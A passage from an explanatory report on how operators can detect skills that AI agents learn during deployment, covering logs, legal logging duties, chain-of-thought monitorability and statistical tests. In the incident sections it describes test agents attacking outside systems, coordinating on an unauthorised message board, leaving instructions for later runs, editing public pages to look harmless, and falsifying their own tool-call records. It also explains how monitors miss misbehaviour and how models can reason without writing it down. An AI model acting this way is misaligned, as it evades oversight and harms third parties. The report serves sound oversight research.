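| 10:02:05 | memory | view the notes folder | folder is empty |
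| 10:02:14 | get_account | customer 8841 | two charges, plan changed mid-month |
| 10:02:31 | refund | duplicate charge | claim rejected |
| 10:02:50 | search_manual | "charged twice plan change" | no matching page |
| 10:03:20 | refund | credit, old plan's code | claim rejected |
| 10:03:52 | close_invoice | old plan | invoice closed |
| 10:04:10 | refund | credit, new plan's code | credit accepted |
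| 10:04:31 | memory | create refunds.txt, five lines | file created |

A week later, a new session handles a similar complaint:

| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20:03 | memory | view the notes folder | refunds.txt |
| 14:20:09 | memory | view refunds.txt | the five lines |
| 14:20:17 | get_account | customer 9127 | two charges, plan changed mid-month |
| 14:20:34 | close_invoice | old plan | invoice closed |
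| 14:20:49 | refund | credit, new plan's code | credit accepted |

With all four columns, a reader can easily follow the change from the two rejected claims to the note and the quick success a week later. The log also keeps the note's original wording, even if someone later deletes or rewrites the file, because the agent passed the text to the memory tool as an argument.

A reader with only the first two columns would see that the first session made eight tool calls in about two and a half minutes, while the second made five in less than a minute. The second would also use fewer tokens, but a simpler complaint could produce the same pattern. The two rejected claims are also hard to spot. The refund tool worked normally and returned an answer, so the software would probably record no error. The reader also can't tell whether the agent was reading its memory or writing to it, because the command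 is one of the arguments. In systems that use the newer memory operations, the log should show which it was.

Suppose a short session like the second one is 90% likely if the agent has the skill and 45% likely if it doesn't, because many complaints are simple. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a 20% prior probability to 33%. In the earlier example, one successful test in a fresh session gave a probability of 69%.

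The content also lets an engineer repeat the run. With the instructions, messages, tool definitions and the name of a frozen model, they can send the model the same input again, or send it without the note. The default fields don't contain enough information for this.

To save money, companies often keep only a random sample of their logs. If a provider keeps 10% of sessions, there is a 10% chance that it keeps the one in which the agent worked out a procedure. If the agent then uses the procedure in 20 later sessions, the chance that the provider keeps at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The provider is therefore much more likely to have a record of the agent using the skill than of the agent learning it. Under the conventions, software that uploads content to a separate store should do so even when the log entry is not part of the sample, which partly solves this problem.

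### Who can see what

Normally, no single party has the whole record. The table shows a common arrangement, in which a company builds an agent on a model that the developer runs on its own servers.

| Party | Can normally see | Normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, outputs, full reasoning and activations, at the time of each request | The scaffold's code, notes the agent hasn't loaded, and what happened to the customer afterwards |
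| Deploying company | Its own scaffold, tools and stored notes, and the text it sends and receives | Activations, and any reasoning the developer withholds |
| Host of the computers | Processor use, network connections, and files without encryption | The content of encrypted files and messages |
| User | Their own conversation and its outcome | Other users' sessions, and usually the tool calls and notes |
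| Outside investigator | Whatever the others hand over | Anything that nobody saved or that someone withheld |

Who can best see a skill depends on where the memory is stored. The tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* keeps the files on the customer's side. Claude sends requests to view or change a file, and the customer's software carries them out. The notes still pass through Anthropic's servers whenever the agent writes or reads them, so Anthropic could see the five-line note at those moments, but it would have no folder to inspect between sessions.

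Some customers also have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store data sent through the tool after returning the response. Anthropic can then monitor the text only while the model is handling the request. Someone who becomes suspicious a month later has to rely on the customer's records. If that customer has left its logs on the default settings, neither company has the text of the session in which the agent learned the procedure, and the note is the only written account of it.

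Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic often give customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. They can also send an encrypted copy, which the customer's software returns with the next request so the model can continue where it stopped. The customer can store this copy but can't read it. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer can decrypt the copy when it comes back but doesn't keep it, so reading the reasoning later would require the customer to supply the copy and the developer to decrypt it. A summary is easier to obtain, but it may omit the step at which the agent worked out why the refund kept failing.

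If a company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer sees none of the runs. The company can record the full reasoning and even the activations, so it could in principle have a more complete record than anyone using a hosted model. It could also record nothing, in which case outsiders could notice a new skill only by its effects.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records. Its rules on logging apply to systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. A billing agent at an internet provider would probably not be one of them. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Three articles deal with logs:

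- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and to support monitoring after the system is on the market.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs that are under its control.
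- Article 26 gives a similar duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It also requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates.

Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

The reference to substantial modification is the closest these articles come to requiring evidence of learning. Gaining an important skill after release could count as a substantial modification, but the Act doesn't list the log fields that would reveal it. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. A log of times, tool names and token counts does record events automatically. It's debatable whether that would satisfy Article 12 for an agent that writes its own procedures, because the evidence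 that the agent's abilities have changed is mostly in the content, which such a log omits.

Each company must keep only the logs "under its control", so a provider that never receives the customer's notes or tool results has no duty to keep them. Six months may also be too short. An agent can save a procedure in January and still be using it in September, and by then the company may have lawfully deleted the log of how the agent arrived at it.

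### Reading the logs

A company can keep every log and still not know what they contain. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from the foundation that hosts the OpenTelemetry project, describes a coding agent's log as a wall of text that is expensive to store and hard to understand. Filtering shortens the log, but whoever sets the filter has to decide what to keep before the agent has learned anything.

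The most detailed public information on how companies read such logs is about the AI agents that write code at the leading AI developers. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The analysis relies on the companies' own public statements.

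OpenAI reports that a frontier reasoning model monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with the review arriving about 30 minutes later. Anthropic has several layers of automated review, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week. Both companies review a session after it has ended, so a warning can arrive after a colleague has approved the agent's code and added it to the product.

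The 99.9% figure measures how much the monitor reads, not how much it detects. The missing 0.1% would matter little if it were random, but more if it came from one unusual tool or team. The article also doesn't give the number of sessions, so it's hard to judge how much thirty summaries a week covers. If there were 10,000 sessions a week and each summary covered one, people would see summaries of 0.3% of them. Those would probably be the sessions that the automated layers flagged as most suspicious, so a person would be unlikely to see a new skill that raised no suspicion.

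A monitor that looks for misbehaviour can also miss learning. The billing agent's second session looks ordinary on its own, with one invoice closed, one credit accepted and no failed attempts. Only a comparison with the earlier session shows that the agent has learned something. A monitor could make that comparison if it kept a record for each type of task and flagged changes in how the agent handles it.

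Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly argue that, through stored memory, a single interaction can affect what an agent does long after the original context has gone. They therefore want safety checks to cover whole sequences of interactions. They also recommend recording, for every action, the evidence the system used, how uncertain it was, and which rule authorised the action. For the billing agent, the entry for each refund would name the note the agent relied on. Their article is a proposal and doesn't test whether such records would be accurate or affordable.

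The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also point out that monitors go out of date. When a company introduces a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them. An agent that learns from its work could create the same mismatch, with no release date to prompt an update. Companies may also remove rules that have never caught anything, which saves reviewers' time but makes rare events harder to detect.

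An agent that submits code usually includes its own explanation of what it did, and the researchers warn that human reviewers who read the explanation first tend to accept it. An operator looking for new skills can use the explanation as a lead, but the commands and results are better evidence of what the agent did.

### What investigators recovered from AISI's test runs

Two incidents in July 2026 show what people can learn from a large set of logs when they have a strong reason to read it. In both, agents were taking cybersecurity tests and had more freedom than they would in ordinary use.

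AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was running a security challenge 122 times with seven models. On 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts.

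The records were detailed enough to assign each action to a run and a model. The institute identified 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it.

The review also found that knowledge had passed between runs that were supposed to be independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. In effect, the agents had an external store on a website the institute didn't run, so a search of the institute's own memory folders would not have found it. The transcript of a later run would show only that the agent had found something useful online,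 so a reader would need to compare the runs to see the link.

The transcripts were also a better record than the public pages, because after someone challenged an agent, it edited those pages to make some of its earlier activity look harmless.

This evidence existed before anyone looked at it. The activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. It is now adding such monitoring and checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. In October, AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

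The institute could not establish from the transcripts when the agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, or how far they believed the situation was fictional. It describes the evidence so far as mixed.

### What investigators recovered from OpenAI's records

In the other, much larger incident, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reconstructed the events and had outside advisers check its main findings. It also let in three independent researchers, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI.

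The two main sources were a copy of an unauthorised message board, on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and full reasoning from one agent's run.

Together, these records let the researchers work out when each agent found the board, first wrote there and joined the attack. About 700 agents eventually joined it. The researchers could also see how the agents organised themselves. One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

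The same records show skills spreading between agents. A few agents developed a way to falsify the record of their own tool calls and posted it on the board, and about 7% of the agents in the dataset came to use it. In the transcript of an agent that picked it up late, the technique would appear without any earlier failed attempts. Tracing it to its source required both the board and the transcripts of the agents that had developed it. The exchanged stores in the simulated bank posed the same difficulty.

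Wijk and colleagues had so much material to read that they had to delegate much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though this also paid for experiments and for analysing the messages. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates from the same records, using looser criteria, were around 50%. The researchers also thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

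The datasets left out a small part of the agents' communication and activity, and many transcripts had gaps. The times of some events were reconstructed and could be slightly wrong. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the researchers don't know why. They also could not test how the main model involved would behave in a similar situation, because they could not run it. OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too.

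The agreement with OpenAI set other limits. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune (2026) reports that the activities leading up to the attack began in May. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI provided much more data when they pointed out gaps, and that this considerably changed their report. An investigator with only the first two days of access would have published a less accurate account and might not have known it.

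According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Running the models would help most with a question about skills, because investigators could test whether an agent can repeat what a transcript shows it did once.

The most troubling finding for anyone who relies on logs is that at least 96 transcripts contained tool calls in which the recorded command or result was not the real one. The automated search missed some cases that the researchers found by other means, so the true number is probably higher. Every example they found was a small test. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" was followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The researchers could not rule out more extensive changes that were harder to detect.

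The agents' reasoning helped to explain such entries. In that example, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the test had worked, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning as well. Investigators with only the commands and results would have seen an odd output with no explanation, and a more careful substitution might not have looked odd.

A record kept by a different system can help verify an agent's log. If a billing agent's log shows that a refund was accepted, the provider can check the payment database, as long as the agent has no permission to change it. The database can confirm that the refund went through, but it would not show how the agent learned to obtain it.

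## Written reasoning as evidence of learning

The billing agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, might show why the agent decided to close the old invoice before filing the credit. The payment database can't show this, and a tool call shows only what the agent did. The chain of thought could contain a line such as "the credit keeps failing because the old plan is still open", which would show that the agent had found a rule. But it is a dependable trace only if a model that works out something new has to write it down. There is an argument that it must if the task is hard enough.

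### Why a hard task should need written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) starts from how a transformer computes. When the model produces a token, information moves only upward through the layers, so each layer can use results from the layers below it but not from those above. To build on a result from the top layer, the model has to write it as a token and then read that token as input.

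This limits how many steps a model can do in sequence without writing. If a model has 60 layers, and each layer can do one step that depends on the step before, then one pass through the model allows 60 such steps, too few for a task that takes 200. If the model writes three tokens before its answer, it gets four passes, or 240 steps, and can finish. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory, because it holds intermediate results. They add that people can normally understand it, because models learn from their training text to write much as people do.

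Korbak and colleagues were concerned with dangerous behaviour that takes a lot of planning, such as sabotage. Their argument applies to learning only if a new skill takes a long sequence of dependent steps, at least at first. This is plausible for a procedure an agent has to work out for itself. For example, a child learning long division writes out every line, and may later do easy cases mentally. It is less plausible for a skill the model only has to recognise, such as giving opposites.

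The architecture limits sequential steps, but this limit only sets a minimum amount of writing, which can be tiny. Three tokens were enough in the example above. In a model with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a reader could learn very little from three. Models usually write far more. Korbak and colleagues attribute some of the extra text to a propensity to reason in writing even when the task doesn't require it, and they warn that monitoring based on this propensity is not generally robust.

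The written steps can also appear outside the chain of thought. Any token the model writes can serve as working memory, including the arguments of a tool call, and each tool result gives the model new input. The billing agent could find its procedure by trying one action after another and reading the rejections, with hardly any reasoning in between. Most of the evidence would then be in the run log, provided the log includes content.

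Even a long and readable chain of thought may leave out the important part, since some of the reasoning can take place in the activations. There is some reason to expect useful content from models that developers have trained to reason in writing through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that the reward normally depends on the final answer, so the training encourages a model to write whatever helps it reach the answer, but not to make its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues list several ways developers could lose this advantage. A penalty on length could teach a model to skip steps, and rewarding the reasoning text itself could make it a less accurate guide to how the model decides.

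### How researchers measure monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. It depends on both the monitor and the agent. For example, an agent that reasons in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't read French. The written reasoning only needs to support the prediction, not describe everything the model computed.

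The OpenAI researchers built 13 evaluations, of three kinds:

1. Intervention tests. The researchers change the prompt, for example by adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and check whether the model's answers change. The monitor has to work out whether the hint influenced the model.
2. Process tests. The researchers choose mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known solution methods and answers that are hard to guess. When the model gets one right, the monitor looks for signs of a valid method. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Every accepted solution uses special relativity.
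3. Outcome-property tests. Here the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes every check, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

The score for a monitor is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. G-mean² is the product of the two rates, so a monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Tossing a coin would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score zero. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading here. If agents cheat in 1% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but has a g-mean² of zero.

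An operator interpreting one flagged run needs the true positive and true negative rates separately, because the likelihood ratio for a flag is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If the true positive rate is 90% and the true negative rate is 80%, the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so a flag raises a 20% prior probability to 53%. If the two rates were swapped, g-mean² would still be 0.72, but the ratio would be 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a flag would raise the same prior to 67%.

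Intervention tests must allow for the possibility that a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint therefore accounts for at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or about 71%, of the hinted answers. Nobody can tell which answers those are, so a monitor gets the maximum true-positive score if it flags at least that share of the hinted answers.

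The same calculation works for a stored note. Suppose the billing agent settles 25% of double-payment complaints without its note and 85% with it. If the note never makes the agent fail, at least 71% of the successes with the note depend on it. If the agent's reasoning refers to the procedure in only 40% of those successes, then the note often affects the outcome without being mentioned in the reasoning.

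In the OpenAI tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that could see only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A company could therefore run a smaller model at a higher reasoning setting and get similar ability that is easier to monitor, though this would take more computing power. Reading the chain of thought was less reliable when the misbehaviour was simple. For example, some agents whose tools had failed pretended to have finished the job, which takes no planning, and the monitors missed some of these cases.

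It also helped to ask models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, while their original reasoning was still in the context window. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. The improvement was larger when the monitor saw the reasoning behind the model's reply as well as the reply itself. An operator could ask the billing agent whether it had relied on something from an earlier case, but should read the reasoning behind its reply as well as the reply.

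Most of these tests look for cheating, deception, flattery or bias. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. A harmless new skill is none of these. The process tests are closer to what an operator would need, because they check whether a step in ordinary work is visible. But they use known theorems that were mostly in the models' training data. A perfect score would therefore show that the monitor can detect the use of a familiar method, but not whether it can detect that a model has just learned one.

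To adapt the process tests for this purpose, researchers could invent a procedure after the model's training had ended, let an agent discover it through trial and error, and check how often the agent's reasoning includes it in later successful runs. They would also need to measure false alarms. Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1 in process tests, because a wrong answer can come from a valid method and a slip in arithmetic. In a test of learning, this would hide an important error, where an agent confidently writes out a procedure that doesn't work.

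The materials for such a test are partly available. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for computing g-mean², so other developers can score their own agents the same way.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

The argument from working memory applies only to tasks that are too hard to do without writing, and there are now fewer such tasks. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models. They conclude that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

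In one test, the institute asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate the difficulty of the problems, not the time the models took.

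The refund procedure has only a few dependent steps, and a member of staff who had seen the rejected claims could probably work it out in well under 40 minutes. Competition mathematics and billing work that take the same time aren't necessarily equally hard, but the comparison suggests that many skills an agent learns at work are not hard enough to force a model like Astra to write out its reasoning.

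OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base model has a lower perplexity. A base model is the model at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

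draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link. It is an awkward result for developers because better prediction is the purpose of pretraining. They can avoid rewarding or punishing the reasoning text, and still end up with a model that writes less of its reasoning because it is better at predicting text.

OpenAI also finds that some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. A looped transformer, for example, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Four loops would raise the limit for the 60-layer model in the earlier example from 60 steps per token to 240, enough to finish the 200-step task without writing anything first.

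draganover notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes the news report that Astra uses a new technique that may have made its reasoning less transparent. The company does say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that it didn't intend this.

Some made-up figures show what an operator loses when an agent writes down less of its reasoning. Suppose an older agent states the refund procedure in its reasoning in 95% of runs if it has the skill, and writes something similar in 5% of runs if it doesn't, perhaps as a guess. A newer agent does more of its reasoning without writing, so it states the procedure in only 40% of runs if it has the skill. Before reading any reasoning, the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent has the skill.

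| Agent | Probability after the reasoning states the procedure | Probability after it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 83% | 1% |
| Newer | 67% | 14% |

A clear statement of the procedure in the newer agent's written reasoning is still fairly good evidence that it has learned the procedure. If an operator read one run of the older agent and found no such statement, they could be nearly sure that it hadn't learned the procedure, but the same result from the newer agent hardly changes the estimate.

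Monitoring an agent's actions does not fully replace reading its written reasoning, since AISI also found that recent models were better at getting past monitors that check only actions. Monitors that read activations might recover some of what a model does not write down.

### How far models can control the text

A model could also write long reasoning that leaves out one particular thing. Researchers study this through controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought.

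In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, researchers gave 13 models ordinary test problems with an added instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The frontier models tested complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that their reasoning was being monitored improved compliance only slightly.

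Results reported later in the year are less reassuring. 凤凰网科技 reports that the newer models AISI tested were better than older ones at omitting specified content, although they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found in its November study that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March results, in which controllability fell with more training, by more than a factor of ten in one open model trained on mathematics. Both could be correct, because the November study reports only that reinforcement learning can have the effect it describes. The outcome may depend on the model and on what the training rewards.

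It is also unclear how much controllability matters. OpenAI calls both controllability and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, though it still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) treats the link between controllability and monitorability as an open question. It cites a finding that a model's ability to control how each sentence begins predicts whether it will obscure its reasoning after training on documents about monitoring, but its ability to switch between upper and lower case does not. A model that can reason in capitals on request may therefore be no better at obscuring its reasoning than one that cannot.

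AISI's tests used explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use. Models also don't always hide their reasoning when they have an incentive to. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own run records, their reasoning remained transparent.

But evidence of a skill can disappear without any attempt to hide it. The internet provider might tell its agent to keep its reasoning brief and leave out account details to protect customers' privacy. If the agent complied, it could leave out the line about the old plan.

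### How practice could shorten the reasoning

In the session where the billing agent discovers its procedure, it has to work out why the claims fail and what to try next. A week later, it only has to read the note and follow its five lines. Because the note replaces some of the earlier reasoning, the operator may see the most reasoning while the agent is learning and very little once it has the skill.

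Devarajan and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect support for this. Runs with access to a full store of learned tools used far fewer tokens than ordinary attempts. However, that count covers everything the run used, and a saved program can replace tool calls and failed attempts as well as reasoning.

The OpenAI and AISI tests described above compare models, prompts and reasoning settings. They don't follow one agent as it repeats a kind of task, so they don't directly measure how practice changes its written steps.

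*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) has evidence on a related effect, in which training changes the model's weights. Some models in its experiments had reasoning that had become compressed and harder to monitor. These models were then trained further to keep as much information as possible about their output in their reasoning, which restored much of what the monitors had lost. This suggests that compressed reasoning can lose information a monitor needs. It doesn't show that a frozen model's reasoning becomes compressed in the same way when it has notes or examples to follow.

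An operator could measure this fairly easily. They would have the agent handle the same new complaints several times with its note and several times without it, and record the success rate, the length of the reasoning, and whether the reasoning stated the procedure. If success rose while the reasoning became shorter and stopped mentioning the procedure, then practice would be removing the evidence of learning from the written reasoning.

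On its own, shorter reasoning is weak evidence of learning. Easier complaints, a lower reasoning setting or a new model version could also shorten it. Monitoring could too, as 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored.

When the reasoning does state the procedure, the operator can test whether the agent relies on that statement. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a chain of thought and checking whether the model's output changes. For the billing agent, the operator would delete every line about closing the old invoice and let the agent continue from there. If it now files the credit first and fails, it was relying on those lines. If it still closes the invoice first, it must be getting the procedure from somewhere else, such as the note, or reasoning it didn't write down. The test requires the full reasoning text and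 a way to resume the run from an edited version, which a company using a hosted model often doesn't have.

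## Detecting a new skill from changes in performance

A company that can't obtain an agent's full reasoning can still measure how well the agent does its job. A change in performance could reveal a skill that doesn't appear in the agent's notes or readable reasoning, but results also change for many reasons unrelated to learning. The company can track results in ordinary work, repeat a fixed test, or run the same tasks with and without the agent's accumulated memory. Each method takes more effort than the one before and rules out more of the other explanations.

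### Tracking ordinary work

The easiest method is to record how often the agent succeeds, what each task costs, and how often a person has to step in. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each of these separately for agents that serve a person's clients, and distinguishing what the model, the platform and human helpers each contribute. The framework has no experimental results yet.

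All three measures can improve without learning. Staff may step in less often because they are busy or have come to trust the agent. Costs can fall because of a scaffold setting, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. The success rate depends on which tasks arrive. Suppose the billing agent settles 80% of simple complaints and 20% of difficult ones. If a third of complaints are simple, it succeeds 40% of the time. If simple complaints rise to 58% of the total, it succeeds 55% of the time, although it has not improved at either kind.

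Real test sets show effects at least this large. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on web-browsing tasks for an agent that had no memory and so couldn't learn from one task to the next. In two groups of tasks, its success rate fell from around 75% at the start to below 40% after about task 150, because the harder tasks came later. If the tasks had come in the opposite order, the same agent would have appeared to improve greatly.

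### Repeating a fixed test

An operator can remove the effect of the task mix by running the agent on the same set of, say, 200 complaints every month. But if the agent saves notes during the test, it may remember the answers next time. In an experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a memory system called Mem0 kept saving memories during testing, so the agents with and without memory differed slightly even before training began. The operator can avoid this problem by testing a copy of the agent and deleting the copy afterwards. Using new complaints of the same kinds also helps show whether the agent has learned a rule or only particular answers.

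A higher score on a fixed test doesn't establish that the agent has learned, because a new model version or a change to the scaffold could also raise it. The test also covers only the tasks that someone chose. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested agents that wrote themselves free-form lessons after each task. The lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm where they didn't quite apply, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. If the test contained only double-payment complaints, the operator might see a clear gain and miss that the agent now closes invoices it should leave open.

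### Running the same tasks with and without memory

For the strongest comparison, the operator makes two copies of the agent with the same model, scaffold, tools and limits. One copy has the accumulated store, and the other starts with an empty one. Both attempt the same new tasks at about the same time. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* writes the result as

ΔP = P_stateful − P_reset

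where P_stateful is performance with the accumulated memory and P_reset is performance without it. If the company has changed the model or the scaffold since the last test, both copies have the change, so it can't by itself create a difference between them. A new model may still make better use of old notes and so widen the gap.

| Possible reason for better results | Tracking ordinary work | Fixed test | With and without memory |
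|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | Not ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| New model version | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| New scaffold or tool | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| More attempts allowed per task | Not ruled out | Ruled out if the limit stays fixed | Ruled out if both copies have the same limit |
| More text in the prompt | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Needs a further comparison |

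The last row matters because the copy with memory usually reads more text and may spend longer on each task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends also comparing it with an agent that reads its whole history, one that searches a fixed set of documents, and one that gets the same amount of computation. If the billing agent did just as well with the ordinary manual as with its notes, the notes would only be supplying facts the company already had.

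The comparison measures only the effect of the memory that the operator removes. The billing agent in the earlier example leaves refund instructions in the comment field of customers' accounts, so emptying its notes folder would make no difference, because both copies could still read the comments. If the agent's weights change during use, the operator has to restore the original weights as well as clear the files.

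The comparison also can't detect a skill that the tasks don't call for. Suppose the agent has learned to split large refunds to avoid review, as in the earlier example. If every complaint in the test set involved one small refund, the two copies would score the same. A ΔP of zero means the memory made no measurable difference on those tasks, but the agent could still have learned a great deal about others.

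### How many tasks it takes

Even with a fair comparison, chance makes success rates vary. Let p₁ be the true success rate before a change and p₂ the rate after it. The number of independent tasks needed in each period is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This is for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a change in the success rate from p₁ to p₂ 80% of the time.

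The formula comes from the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the difference between two observed success rates:

standard error = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For it to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula, in which 7.84 is 2.8 squared.

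For a rise from 40% to 55%, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) = 3.82 and the bottom is 0.15² = 0.0225, so n is about 170. For a rise from 5% to 10%, n is larger, about 430, because the rate has moved by only five percentage points, even though the agent has become twice as likely to succeed.

A skill that the agent rarely uses is much harder to detect. Suppose the internet provider's agent handles 1,000 complaints a month and settles 60% of them. Complaints about double payments make up 2% of the total, and the agent's success rate on these rises from 10% to 90%. Its overall success rate rises by only 1.6 points. Detecting that rise takes about 14,600 complaints from before the change and as many from after it, or more than 14 months of data for each period.

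The task is far easier if the provider counts double payments separately. The formula is unreliable for very small samples, but an exact test needs only about seven such complaints in each period, which would arrive in less than two weeks. However, the provider has to know which category to count. An operator who tracks 200 types of complaint at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms each time, even if the agent has learned nothing. Dividing the 5% by 200 keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but detecting a change in any one type then takes about 2.6 times as many complaints.

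Learning is also hard to detect when it occurs in only one customer's copy of an agent. The operator needs 170 relevant tasks from before the change and another 170 from after it, and a copy that handles five a week takes 34 weeks to produce each set. Pooling results from 100 customers provides more data but dilutes the change. If one copy in 100 improves from 40% to 55%, the average rises by 0.15 percentage points, which would take about 1.7 million tasks in each period to detect.

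Running the same tasks with and without memory also reduces the sample size, because the difficulty of each task affects both runs. Suppose 17% of tasks succeed only with the memory and 2% succeed only without it, which is again a difference of 15 points. The number of tasks needed is then

n ≈ 7.84 [0.17 + 0.02 − (0.17 − 0.02)²] / (0.17 − 0.02)² ≈ 58

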